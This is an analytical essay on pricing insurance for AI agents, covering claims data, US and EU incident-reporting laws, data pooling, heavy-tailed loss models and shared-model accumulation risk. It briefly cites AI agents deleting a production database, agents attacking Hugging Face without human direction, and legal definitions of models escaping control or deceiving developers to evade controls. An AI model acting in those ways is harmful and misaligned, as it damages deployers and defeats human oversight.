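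Real logs were much less informative. Xu and colleagues tested the score on 5,000 coding sessions and got an AUC of 0.637, which means that, given one failed session and one successful one, the score would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. A neural network trained directly on the sequence of actions reached only 0.676, so the logs may partly explain the low AUC. Neither figure measures how well the methods predict insurance claims, because the sessions didn't lead to any.

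The team also had experts audit 300 labels that the method had assigned to real coding sessions, and the experts left 295 unchanged. This shows that the rules produce results experts find reasonable. But the experts were checking suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely, and they fully endorsed the reasoning about losses in only 53.7% of cases. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the audit couldn't confirm the dollar amounts.

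The price depends largely on the value of the assets a customer is assumed to expose. The method assumes that a typical customer exposes $2,000 if its agent only reads, $35,000 if it writes code and $250,000 if it handles financial operations. If the real figure for financial firms were twice as high, their expected losses could roughly double with no change in the logs.

The method is more convincing as a way to decide which actions a person should check. On 1,000 real coding sessions, it cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72% while sending 18.8% of sessions for review. A panel of AI models achieved about the same reduction but sent 51.3% for review. The comparison depends less on the exact loss amounts because it used the same estimates for both approaches.

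Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions because, as they show mathematically, the number of comparable tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must use to describe the agent's behaviour. A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of such features.

### Whether claims tables will always lag

Trout and colleagues argue that claims tables will always lag behind agents, so the usual approach of starting small and expanding as data accumulates won't work. The argument suits AIUC's business, but the calculation of 94 claims a month partly supports it.

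The case for existing methods is that actuaries have always had to price risks that change. They can give recent claims more weight, adjust for trends and use other information where claims are lacking. *Actuarial Review* (2026), the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, takes roughly this view in its May/June issue. It describes AI agents as hard to underwrite but presents understanding and assigning the risk as a familiar challenge for the profession. The Actuary's *Insights* column on AI insurability is less confident, saying generative AI demands "not just actuarial refinement" but also better education about governance and safe use.

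Both sides would combine claims with other evidence, but they disagree about whether insurers will ever be able to rely mainly on claims. The answer may differ for frequency and cost. The NAIC's count of paid US cyber claims is about 830 a month, if it covers one year. If agent insurance grew to that size and insurers pooled their data, they could easily get the 94 claims a month needed to keep their frequency estimate up to date. They would still fall far short of the 2,400 a month needed for the pure premium with a CV of 5. Claims tables could then work for small, common losses, but insurers would still need other evidence for large ones.

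Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a test score predicts claims on AI agents. Proeve says he has not seen anyone connect a test result to the frequency of losses, then to their cost, and finally to a whole portfolio. Even Trout and colleagues say insurers still have to learn which evaluations are most predictive.

One proposed model is fire insurance. ISO scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. The evidence cited for such scoring schedules is a finding that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That finding supports the codes, but it doesn't show that a score for an AI agent would predict its losses.

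An insurer would need far fewer claims to test whether an agent's score predicts claims than to set a price from claims. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have agents with good scores and average 0.01 claims per firm-year, while the other half have agents with poor scores and average 0.02. A study of about 4,700 firm-years, with around 70 claims, would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The insurer would have to record each score before any loss occurred. If it tested agents only after a claim, it might be testing a different model from the one involved in the loss, and it would have no scores for customers who never claimed.

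## Who could collect the missing records

To test whether an agent's score predicts claims, someone would need the score, a record of the agent's work and the cost of any losses. No single organisation holds all of these.

### Three linked tables

The smallest data set that could support a price has three tables, one each for claims, events and deployments. Reference numbers link each claim to an event, and each event to the deployment where it happened.

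| Table | What one row describes | Minimum contents | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | One agent at one deployer in one month | Model version, permissions, test score, amount of work done | Deployers and model providers |
| Events | One failure or attack that caused a loss | Deployment number, dates, causes, full cost before insurance | Mostly deployers; courts, if someone sues |
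| Claims | One request for payment under one policy | Event number, policy terms, payments and reserves | Insurers |

The first table also covers agents that never cause a loss. Events and claims need separate tables because most small events lead to no claim, and one large event can lead to several.

Suppose an insurer's customers use agents that issue 40 million refunds a year. The agents cause 400 loss events, 30 of which exceed the $25,000 deductible. The insurer pays an average of $60,000 on those 30, or $1.8 million in total, so the pure premium is $45,000 per million refunds.

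The insurer now wants to offer a $10,000 deductible. It would pay $15,000 more on each of the 30 claims, which adds $450,000. If another 50 events cost between $10,000 and $25,000, averaging $15,000, the insurer would pay an average of $5,000 on each, which adds $250,000. The pure premium would rise to $62,500 per million refunds. An insurer with only the claims table wouldn't know about the 50 smaller events and would calculate $56,250, which is 10% too low.

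Each holder has reasons to keep its records private. A deployer that documents a failure creates evidence for anyone who sues it. It may also never work out what a small failure cost. A model provider has promised its customers confidentiality and doesn't want to publicize its model's mistakes. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers could be persuaded to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. They add that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Court records are the most open of these sources, but few concern losses caused by agents.

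### What the new reporting laws will collect

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027.

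All three apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million, but the duty to report incidents applies to all of them. The three laws define a reportable incident in the same way:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
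- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
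- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The Replit deletion does not meet any of these conditions, and neither would the $1 million in mistaken refunds from the earlier example. Even a $900 million loss would not count as a catastrophe if nobody was hurt. The largest standalone AI policies that Trout and colleagues found had limits of $50 million, or 5% of the property damage threshold.

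Larger incidents could also fall outside the definition. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents acted without human direction, but no injury or billion-dollar loss has become public. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth condition describes. The Binance theft exceeded $1 billion, but people carried it out, and it is unclear how much the AI tool contributed. Even if the theft qualified, Binance would have to report it only if it had trained a frontier model.

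The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

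| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Financial threshold | Over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same | No fixed amount |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Faster deadline | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same | Same | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
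| Cost or exposure field | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither, but estimates the number of users affected |
| What insurers can see | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary by 2029 | Probably little, since reports go to regulators |

The three states' reporting systems must collect the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws. New York's reports go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers, but the Act gives insurers no right to see them.

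The yearly summaries could also count the same incident three times. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it operates there. The developer may therefore have to report one incident to all three states, and an actuary who sees only anonymised totals could not remove the duplicates.

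The state laws are meant to ensure that governments are warned about catastrophes, and a short report within 72 hours may do that well, even if it is of little use for pricing.

The EU's rules also leave out most ordinary agent losses, because an agent that writes code or issues refunds will not usually count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This test is better suited to physical damage than to losses such as misdirected payments.

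The EU reports could still be useful for discrimination, where claims often take years to appear. The draft guidance gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The provider would have to report the exclusion within 15 days of learning of it, possibly long before a rejected applicant sues.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form that companies would fill in, has fields for the software version, the dates of the incident and its detection, and the provider's view of the root causes. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include changes to log files. Insurers would benefit from similar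 rules for their own customers.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says the deployer takes over the reporting duties if it can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. The EU AI Act is the only one of the four regimes that can require a report from a company that merely uses the AI.

Few EU reports are likely soon. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a later chapter, so its start date may not have moved. But the delayed sections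 include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little effect until those rules apply.

The EU also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. The European Commission published the form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. This duty covers the companies behind most agents, but Trout and colleagues expect that only regulators will see much of the data from either EU regime.

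Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, similar to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for cyberattacks. Those rules require listed companies to describe the likely financial impact of any cyber incident that matters to investors. A similar rule for AI would require the company that suffered the loss to report it, and would produce some information about cost. It would omit private companies and most small losses, since $1 million in mistaken refunds would hardly matter to investors in a large retailer.

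A broader law would be hard to design. Some reviewers of Trout and colleagues' paper pointed out that agents work in so many industries that detailed reporting could overburden deployers. They suggested that an AI reporting system cover only general types of agent failure and leave industry details to existing systems. This compromise would be reasonable for an events table, as long as the reports included a cost and insurers could match them to exposure.

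### What voluntary reports can show

Trout and colleagues also propose that the US government's AI standards centre run a voluntary, anonymised database that developers, their employees, deployers and insurers could report to. They modelled it partly on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used since 1976 to report mistakes and hazards in confidence. NASA removes identifying details before releasing the reports. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

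The system is good at revealing hazards, but it can't measure how often incidents occur. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself says the reports can't be used to determine the total number of incidents or establish a reliable trend. If reports of a problem rise from 100 to 200 a year, the problem may have become twice as common, or pilots may have gone from reporting 10% of cases to reporting 20%. Knowing the number of flights would not solve this, because the share of incidents that people report would still be unknown.

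A voluntary AI database would have the same limitation and would also need a different incentive. Pilots who report a mistake gain protection from a penalty, but deployers often have more to fear from customers' lawsuits, which a standards centre can't prevent. Lawmakers could bar the use of these reports in court, or insurers could promise not to raise a deployer's premium because of a near miss it reported.

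### Learning from closed claims

Anaesthetists learned from insurers' files without any measure of exposure. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project to study closed malpractice claims. Practising anaesthetists visited the insurers, read the medical and legal records, and recorded on a standard form what had gone wrong, how badly it had harmed the patient and what the insurer had paid.

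In 1990, Robert Caplan and colleagues published an analysis of 1,541 claims. Breathing problems accounted for 522 of them, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. The reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72% of these outcomes. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood and devices that measure carbon dioxide in the breath were especially relevant.

Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths and with making insurance easier to get. The project's own data cast some doubt on how much of the improvement came from monitoring. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Frederick Cheney and colleagues studied 6,894 claims and found that the share involving death or permanent brain damage had been falling since 1975. Use of the two monitors in these cases rose from 6% in 1985 to 70% in 1989, but the overall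 decline did not speed up. Breathing problems did come to account for a smaller share of the worst injuries, which suggests the monitors helped with the problem they were designed to detect.

Claims alone can't show whether anaesthesia became safer, because the project didn't know how many operations had taken place. The share of claims involving death can fall because fewer patients die or because more patients claim for minor injuries. Robert Lagasse used other evidence in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002) to question whether deaths from anaesthesia had fallen as much as the profession believed.

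The anaesthetists' judgments about prevention may also have been too confident. In a separate experiment, Caplan and colleagues found that anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when they believed the injury was permanent. People who investigate agent failures could have the same bias, so insurers should ask some reviewers to assess the agent's actions before they learn how large the loss was.

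Even 100 claims would justify starting a similar project for AI agents. The project could not produce a price, but it might show, for example, that a limit on bulk changes would have prevented a third of the losses. Insurers could then require that limit and measure whether claims fell. The main obstacle is that insurers may not have 100 claims they can identify as agent losses.

### Who gains from a shared pool

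Pooling claims data helps small insurers much more than large ones. Suppose one insurer receives 80 agent claims a month and four others receive five each. If old claims lose half their weight every four months, as in the earlier calculation, the large insurer can estimate its claim frequency to within about 5.4%, 90% of the time, and each small insurer to within about 22%. If their customers are similar and they pool their claims, all five can estimate it to within 4.8%.

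The large insurer would therefore gain almost nothing and give its competitors most of what it knows. It might also have spent heavily on classifying its customers' agents, and competitors could use that work to attract its safest customers. Newcomers, by contrast, have an incentive to join the pool. AIUC, Trout's employer, would probably be one of the main beneficiaries of the pool his paper recommends.

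If data on agents goes out of date as quickly as Trout and colleagues expect, a large insurer has less to lose by sharing its data, but it still has no reason to pay for a pool. It would have more reason to join if the pool charged members according to how much data they took out compared with what they put in. Insurers could also start by sharing only information about the causes of losses, which improves safety for everyone and reveals little about prices. CyberAcuView, the cyber insurers' pool, shows that large companies will cooperate eventually, though it took them about two decades.

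US antitrust law gives insurers broad latitude to pool loss data. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, and insurers have long relied on this exemption to combine data on their past losses. Agreements on final prices are more sensitive, and around 1990 ISO stopped recommending full rates for most lines of insurance. It now publishes expected claims costs, and each insurer adds its own expenses and profit.

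The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In 1988, several states began suing insurers, reinsurers and ISO over an alleged conspiracy to force changes to the standard general liability policy, partly by refusing to reinsure the old version. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed some of the boycott claims to proceed. Insurers that share data on agent losses should therefore avoid agreeing with each other to refuse cover for those losses.

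The exemption may not help with the deployments table either, because model providers and deployers are not insurers. Ordinary antitrust law would probably apply to any agreement among them to share data. That law often permits companies to share old, combined figures through an independent body, but they would need legal advice before sharing anything about prices or current customers.

### When exclusions remove the claims

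An exclusion for AI losses removes the record of a loss as well as the payment. A policyholder who knows that AI losses are excluded has little reason to report one. If it does report one, the insurer may close the claim at zero without working out what the event cost. Later readers of the file may then be unable to tell an expensive loss from a trivial one.

The claims that remain can also be misleading. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 firms that use agents heavily, with 0.05 AI losses per firm per year, and 8,000 light users, with 0.005. If it excludes AI losses for the heavy users only, it will record 40 AI claims a year from the 8,000 light users, a frequency of 0.005. If it later uses that frequency to price AI cover for the heavy users, and their average claim is the same size, it will charge a tenth of what it needs.

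Insurers could keep some of the loss data by offering a small amount of cover for AI losses instead of excluding them. If an insurer paid up to $50,000 per loss and covered 10,000 firms that averaged 0.02 losses each per year, it would receive about 200 claims a year. These would cost it at most $10 million, or $1,000 per firm, and it could estimate loss frequency to within about 12%. It would need an overall cap on payments in case a single fault affected many customers. It should also require customers to document the full loss, because otherwise its files would not show costs above $50,000.

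Adding two fields to existing claims systems would cost even less. One would record whether an AI agent was involved, and the other the estimated loss on claims the insurer refuses. The first would begin to reveal the losses that insurers already pay under silent coverage. The second would capture only the excluded losses that customers report, so insurers couldn't use it to calculate a frequency.

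Large companies that insure themselves pay for their AI agents' mistakes, so their accounts should contain costs that insurers' files lack. Brokers could collect these figures when the companies seek insurance for losses above the amount they cover themselves. The companies would have an incentive to understate their losses, so an insurer would want to check the figures against logs and payments.

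Regulators could make the claims table more complete. Trout and colleagues suggest that the NAIC and Lloyd's encourage or require insurers to report their number of AI policies in force, premiums and loss ratios. The NAIC already collects similar figures for cyber insurance. If insurers also reported the number of paid claims, readers could calculate claim frequency per policy, though not per unit of agent work.

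Trout and colleagues also suggest that UK regulators and Lloyd's set a date for ending silent AI coverage. This would produce better data only if insurers replaced silent coverage with express coverage. If most of them chose exclusions instead, they would stop receiving these claims just as they were learning to identify them. Trout and colleagues consider losses from failures at the model providers uninsurable and advise excluding them for now. That may be prudent, but insurers would then collect almost no claims data on the failures most likely to affect many customers at once.

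## Losses dominated by a few extreme events

Even if insurers pooled 1,000 agent losses and knew the full cost of each, the average could mislead them, because the next loss might cost more than the first 1,000 combined. The chance of that depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

Actuaries often describe large losses with the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

If losses of at least m follow a power law, the chance that a loss X exceeds x is P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m. The tail index, α, determines how fast this chance falls as x grows. With m = $10,000 and α = 1.5, 1 loss in 32 exceeds $100,000 and 1 in 1,000 exceeds $1 million. With α = 0.9, those figures become 1 in 8 and 1 in 63.

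A distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large losses make up much of the total. In a Pareto distribution, the largest 1% of losses account for 22% of the expected total when the tail index α is 1.5, and 46% when it is 1.2.

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. At α = 0.9, losses ten times as large are only about eight times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the expected cost than the last, and the sum grows without limit. Every actual loss is finite, but the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and no number of uncapped claims is enough to meet the earlier standard for a reliable price.

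No real loss can exceed all the money in the world, so the true mean must be finite. But Chen and Wang (2024) argue in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better, and that cutting the distribution off at some maximum can give misleading results.

### What a limit does to the price

An insurer that pays at most L per loss has a finite expected payment whatever the value of α. It equals m plus, for each further dollar up to L, the chance that the loss reaches that dollar. For any α other than 1, this comes to

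m[α − (m/L)^(α−1)] ÷ (α − 1)

The table gives the expected payment per loss when m is $10,000 and there is no deductible.

| Limit per loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $28,000 | $40,100 | $68,500 |
| $10 million | $29,400 | $47,400 | $110,000 |
| $1 billion | $29,900 | $55,000 | $226,000 |
| None | $30,000 | $60,000 | Infinite |

An insurer offering high limits needs a good estimate of α. Raising the limit from $10 million to $1 billion adds only about 2% to the expected payment if α is 1.5, but more than doubles it if α is 0.9. The right price at α = 0.9 is 2.4 times the price at α = 1.5 for a $1 million limit, and 7.6 times for a $1 billion limit.

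### How little 25 losses reveal

The most common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. An actuary picks a threshold, divides each loss above the threshold by it, takes the natural logarithm of each result and averages the logarithms. The estimate of α is 1 divided by that average.

Suppose the threshold is $1 million and five losses exceed it, at $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $10 million. The natural logarithms of the ratios of loss to threshold average 0.99, and the estimated tail index is the reciprocal of that average, about 1.0. If the largest loss had been $100 million instead, the estimate would be about 0.7.

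The standard error of the estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of large losses. With 25 large losses and an estimate of 1.2, it is 1.2 ÷ 5 = 0.24. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.73 to 1.67, so the data can't show whether the mean is finite. Across that range, under the assumptions of the table above, the expected payment could be anywhere from about $24,000 to $101,000 with a $1 million limit, and from $25,000 to $802,000 with a $1 billion limit.

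If the estimate stayed at 1.2, the insurer would need about 139 large losses to bring the bottom of the range up to 1. Chen and Wang say that analysts can use roughly the largest 1% to 5% of a sample. The insurer would therefore need a sample of about 2,800 to 14,000 losses.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the actuary chose the right threshold. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) tried two ways of choosing it on 12,551 non-cyber operational losses involving negligence. The Hill estimate was 1.13 (range 1.01 to 1.25) from the largest 353 losses and 0.85 (range 0.80 to 0.90) from the largest 1,179. The first range implies that the mean is finite, and the second that it is infinite. A second estimator, which the team prefers because it is less biased, gave 1.11 and 0.98, which are closer together but still on opposite sides of 1.

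### Estimates from cyber losses

Nobody has enough priced agent losses to estimate α, so cyber losses are the obvious source for a starting value. Eling and colleagues used two commercial databases, Advisen and SAS, with events since 2001. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used Advisen events from 2008 to 2020. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) used cyber complaints. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024.

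These studies report α in different forms. The complaints study gives values of 0.81 to 0.85 for 1/α, so its α is about 1.2 and the mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues give 1.74 for α + 1, so their α is 0.74 and the mean is infinite. Mistaking either figure for α would reverse the conclusion about whether the mean is finite. The table converts all the figures to α.

| Source | What it measured | α | 95% range |
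|---|---|---|---|
| Eling and colleagues, Advisen | Cost of 87 large malicious events | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Eling and colleagues, Advisen | Cost of 34 large negligent events | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| Eling and colleagues, SAS | Cost of 67 large malicious events | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Eling and colleagues, SAS | Cost of 43 large negligent events | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | Cost, by type of event and industry | Typically below 0.5 | – |
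| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Cyber complaints, by type | About 1.2 | – |
| Henderson and colleagues | Number of victims per event | 0.74 | – |

Chen and Wang also cite two earlier studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. Most estimates are therefore below 1, and Malavasi and colleagues conclude that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. Their conclusion is reasonable given their data, but the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Three of the four ranges from Eling and colleagues include 1, and two of the studies rely on Advisen, which seldom records what an event cost. Eling and colleagues had a cost for 5,789 of 111,253 incidents, and Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of 132,126 events.

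If the cost of a huge loss is more likely to become public than the cost of a small one, the data will overstate the share of losses that are huge. Eling and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing incidents shortly before and after US states began requiring companies to report data breaches. They found no clear change in the size of the losses or of the companies. This is reassuring for breaches of personal data, but the test doesn't cover deleted databases or failed systems.

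The negligent events most closely match an agent's own mistakes because they involve no malicious outsider. The estimates from the two databases also differ most for these events, at 0.64 for Advisen and 1.15 for SAS. Eling and colleagues note that Advisen contains more accidental data disclosures, while SAS includes only losses above $100,000. Such losses can be very uneven. In Malavasi and colleagues' data, 39 cases of IT processing errors had a median cost of $2.6 million and a mean of $86.4 million.

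Henderson and colleagues estimated the tail for the number of victims, and the tail for money could be different. If an event's cost rose in proportion to its number of victims, α would be 0.74 for both. But if large events cost less per victim, so that cost rose with the number of victims to the power 0.7, α for money would be 0.74 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean would be finite. The team also couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean. They estimated that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would happen about once in 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate was 621 years.

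Cyber insurance prices contain little information about the largest losses, because insurers set them for policies with limits. This weakens one published case for a light tail, which is based on Woods and colleagues' study of those prices. Eling and colleagues note that a gamma distribution, which is skewed but not heavy-tailed, fitted better in that study.

### How large agent losses can get

Trout and colleagues cite wrongful death suits as evidence that the worst AI losses are getting larger, and think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also contrast the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented with a 2025 lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. The company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost Wolf River tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues think losses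 are growing because AI systems are gaining new capabilities faster than they are becoming reliable, so people trust them with work where a mistake costs more.

The explanation is plausible, but a few prominent cases are weak evidence of a trend. The Air Canada case was well known but not necessarily the largest AI loss of 2022. The largest loss also tends to increase as more losses are collected, even if their distribution stays the same. For Pareto losses, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of losses raised to the power 1/α. AIUC's incident index rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025. If the number of losses had risen as much and α were 1.2, the largest loss would typically have tripled with no change in the underlying severity.

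The largest known AI-related losses are no better a basis for estimating α, because none came from a business's AI agent making a mistake in its work. They include the $6.3 billion Binance theft, in which the AI tool's role is unclear, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tufts Now reports another, a 2025 Florida verdict of more than $240 million against Tesla, which the jury found partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software. Published loss figures for agents' mistakes are far smaller. For example, one team valued the mistaken cryptocurrency transfer at $441,000.

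These amounts also measure different things, namely stolen assets, a settlement, a jury award and the market value of some tokens. They became known partly because they were large or unusual. To estimate α, an actuary would need every loss above a fixed threshold from a defined group of agents, including those that nobody reported on. Xu and colleagues checked their severity scale against public losses ranging from small customer-service disputes to a billion-dollar disruption of payment systems. This check shows that the scale covers a realistic range, but not how common losses of each size are.

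There is still good reason to expect a heavy tail. Chen and Wang list company size among the quantities that follow a power law, with α of about 1. If losing a database cost any company roughly one day's revenue, an insurer covering companies of all sizes would see losses with α of about 1, even though each company's own losses were predictable.

*Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (Powers and Xu, 2025) proves that, for a common family of light-tailed losses, combining losses from many customers produces a heavy tail only if the customers' average losses are heavy-tailed. An insurer can therefore remove much of this kind of tail by pricing large and small customers separately. It can't do the same for a tail that comes from the agent, for instance if most of its errors at one customer cost $500 but a few shut down the whole business.

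The tail may also change as companies learn to contain failures. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analysed 60,767 security incidents at one large organisation over more than six years. The effort needed to resolve them followed a power law, but the distribution became less skewed over time. Because the study measured effort rather than money, it doesn't show that financial losses would also become less skewed. Some controls, however, set a maximum loss. An agent that can issue at most 500 refunds a day, of up to $200 each, can't pay out more than $100,000 in mistaken refunds that day.

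### When pooling makes large losses worse

Insurance normally works because independent losses average out across many policies. If the variance is finite, quadrupling the number of losses halves the typical error in the average. With a heavier tail, halving the error takes about eight times as many losses at a tail index α of 1.5, and about 64 times as many at 1.2.

If α is 1 or less, pooling can increase the risk. Suppose two insurers each face one loss with m = $10,000 and α = 0.5. If each covers its own loss, each has a 10% chance of paying more than $1 million. If they pool the losses and split the total equally, that chance rises to 14.1% for each insurer.

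A very high average nearly always comes from one enormous loss. A pool of n losses has n chances of including such a loss, but the loss has to be n times as large to push the average equally high. A loss n times as large is n^α times as rare, so pooling multiplies the chance of a very high average by about n × n^(−α), or n^(1−α). For 100 losses, that is about 1.6 at α = 0.9 and 0.1 at α = 1.5.

In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved a strong form of this result for independent losses that all follow the same Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less. An insurer that holds shares of several such losses is at least as likely to lose more than any given amount as one that holds the same total share of a single loss. Any insurer that prefers smaller losses should therefore refuse to pool, whatever its attitude to risk. Chen and Wang also describe a market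 model in which insurers facing such losses might swap whole risks but would never divide them.

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) traces the idea to a 2002 proof for two losses with α = 0.5, the case in the example above. Later work extended the proof to independent Pareto losses with different distributions. The proofs still require an infinite mean, so they don't apply exactly to losses with a maximum.

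When losses have a maximum, sharing them among many insurers reduces each insurer's risk of a large payment, but sharing them among only a few can increase it. Suppose the losses in the example can't exceed $1 million each. An insurer that keeps its own loss has a 14% chance of paying more than $500,000. If two insurers share their losses equally, that chance rises to 20% for each. If 100 insurers do so, each almost certainly pays between about $95,000 and $285,000, with an expected payment of $190,000.

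All 100 insurers would benefit from this pool, but no two of them would want to start it. Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden called this kind of problem a "nondiversification trap" in 2009. In their model, the insurers have limited liability, which caps what each can lose. Eling and colleagues summarise the model as showing that insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to share them through reinsurance, even though the market has enough capacity. They think the trap helps explain why most cyber policies offer less than $1 million of cover. Low limits could also reflect caution about an unfamiliar risk. The rapid growth of cyber insurance shows that a heavy tail doesn't prevent a market from forming.

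For policies with limits, Trout and colleagues go too far in warning that with sufficiently heavy tails "portfolio diversification breaks down entirely". The table uses the earlier standard for a reliable pure premium, which must be within 5% of the true value 90% of the time, for losses with m = $10,000.

| Limit per loss | Claims needed, α = 1.2 | Claims needed, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | About 6,600 | About 6,600 |
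| $10 million | About 30,000 | About 33,000 |
| $1 billion | About 890,000 | About 1.2 million |

The limit matters far more here than whether the uncapped mean is finite. At either value of α, a large insurer or a pool could plausibly collect enough claims with a $1 million limit, but almost certainly not with a $1 billion limit, and agents would change long before it had collected them. These figures are again approximate and assume that losses are independent, which may not be true of agents that run on the same model.

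## One fault that hits many policyholders at once

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms whose agents all run on the same model. In a normal year, claims cost it an average of $1,500 per policy, as in the first worked example. Each year there is also a 1% chance that the model fails in a way that costs the insurer $200,000 on every policy. The expected loss per policy is

0.99 × $1,500 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $3,485

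which comes to about $35 million a year for all 10,000. But the insurer will never have a year that costs anything like $35 million. It will pay about $15 million in a normal year and $2 billion in a failure year.

### Why more policies don't help

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Pooling averages out independent losses, but not losses from a shared failure, because the firms all have them at the same time.

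Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that pooling can't remove. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

q(1 − q)(F − N)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, F is the average loss per policy in a failure year and N is the average in a normal year. In the example, the standard deviation can't fall below √(0.01 × 0.99) × $198,500, or about $19,750.

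The table assumes that each firm has 0.02 ordinary claims a year, with an average cost of $75,000 and a coefficient of variation of 5.

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent claims only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,400 | $20,500 |
| 10,000 | $540 | $19,760 |
| 1,000,000 | $54 | $19,750 |

Even an insurer that charges the right pure premium may not have enough money when the failure happens. After paying ordinary claims, it would have about $20 million a year left to save, so saving $2 billion would take a century, and the failure could come in the first year. If investors or reinsurers charged 8% a year to guarantee the missing money, that would cost about $15,700 per policy, more than four times the expected loss.

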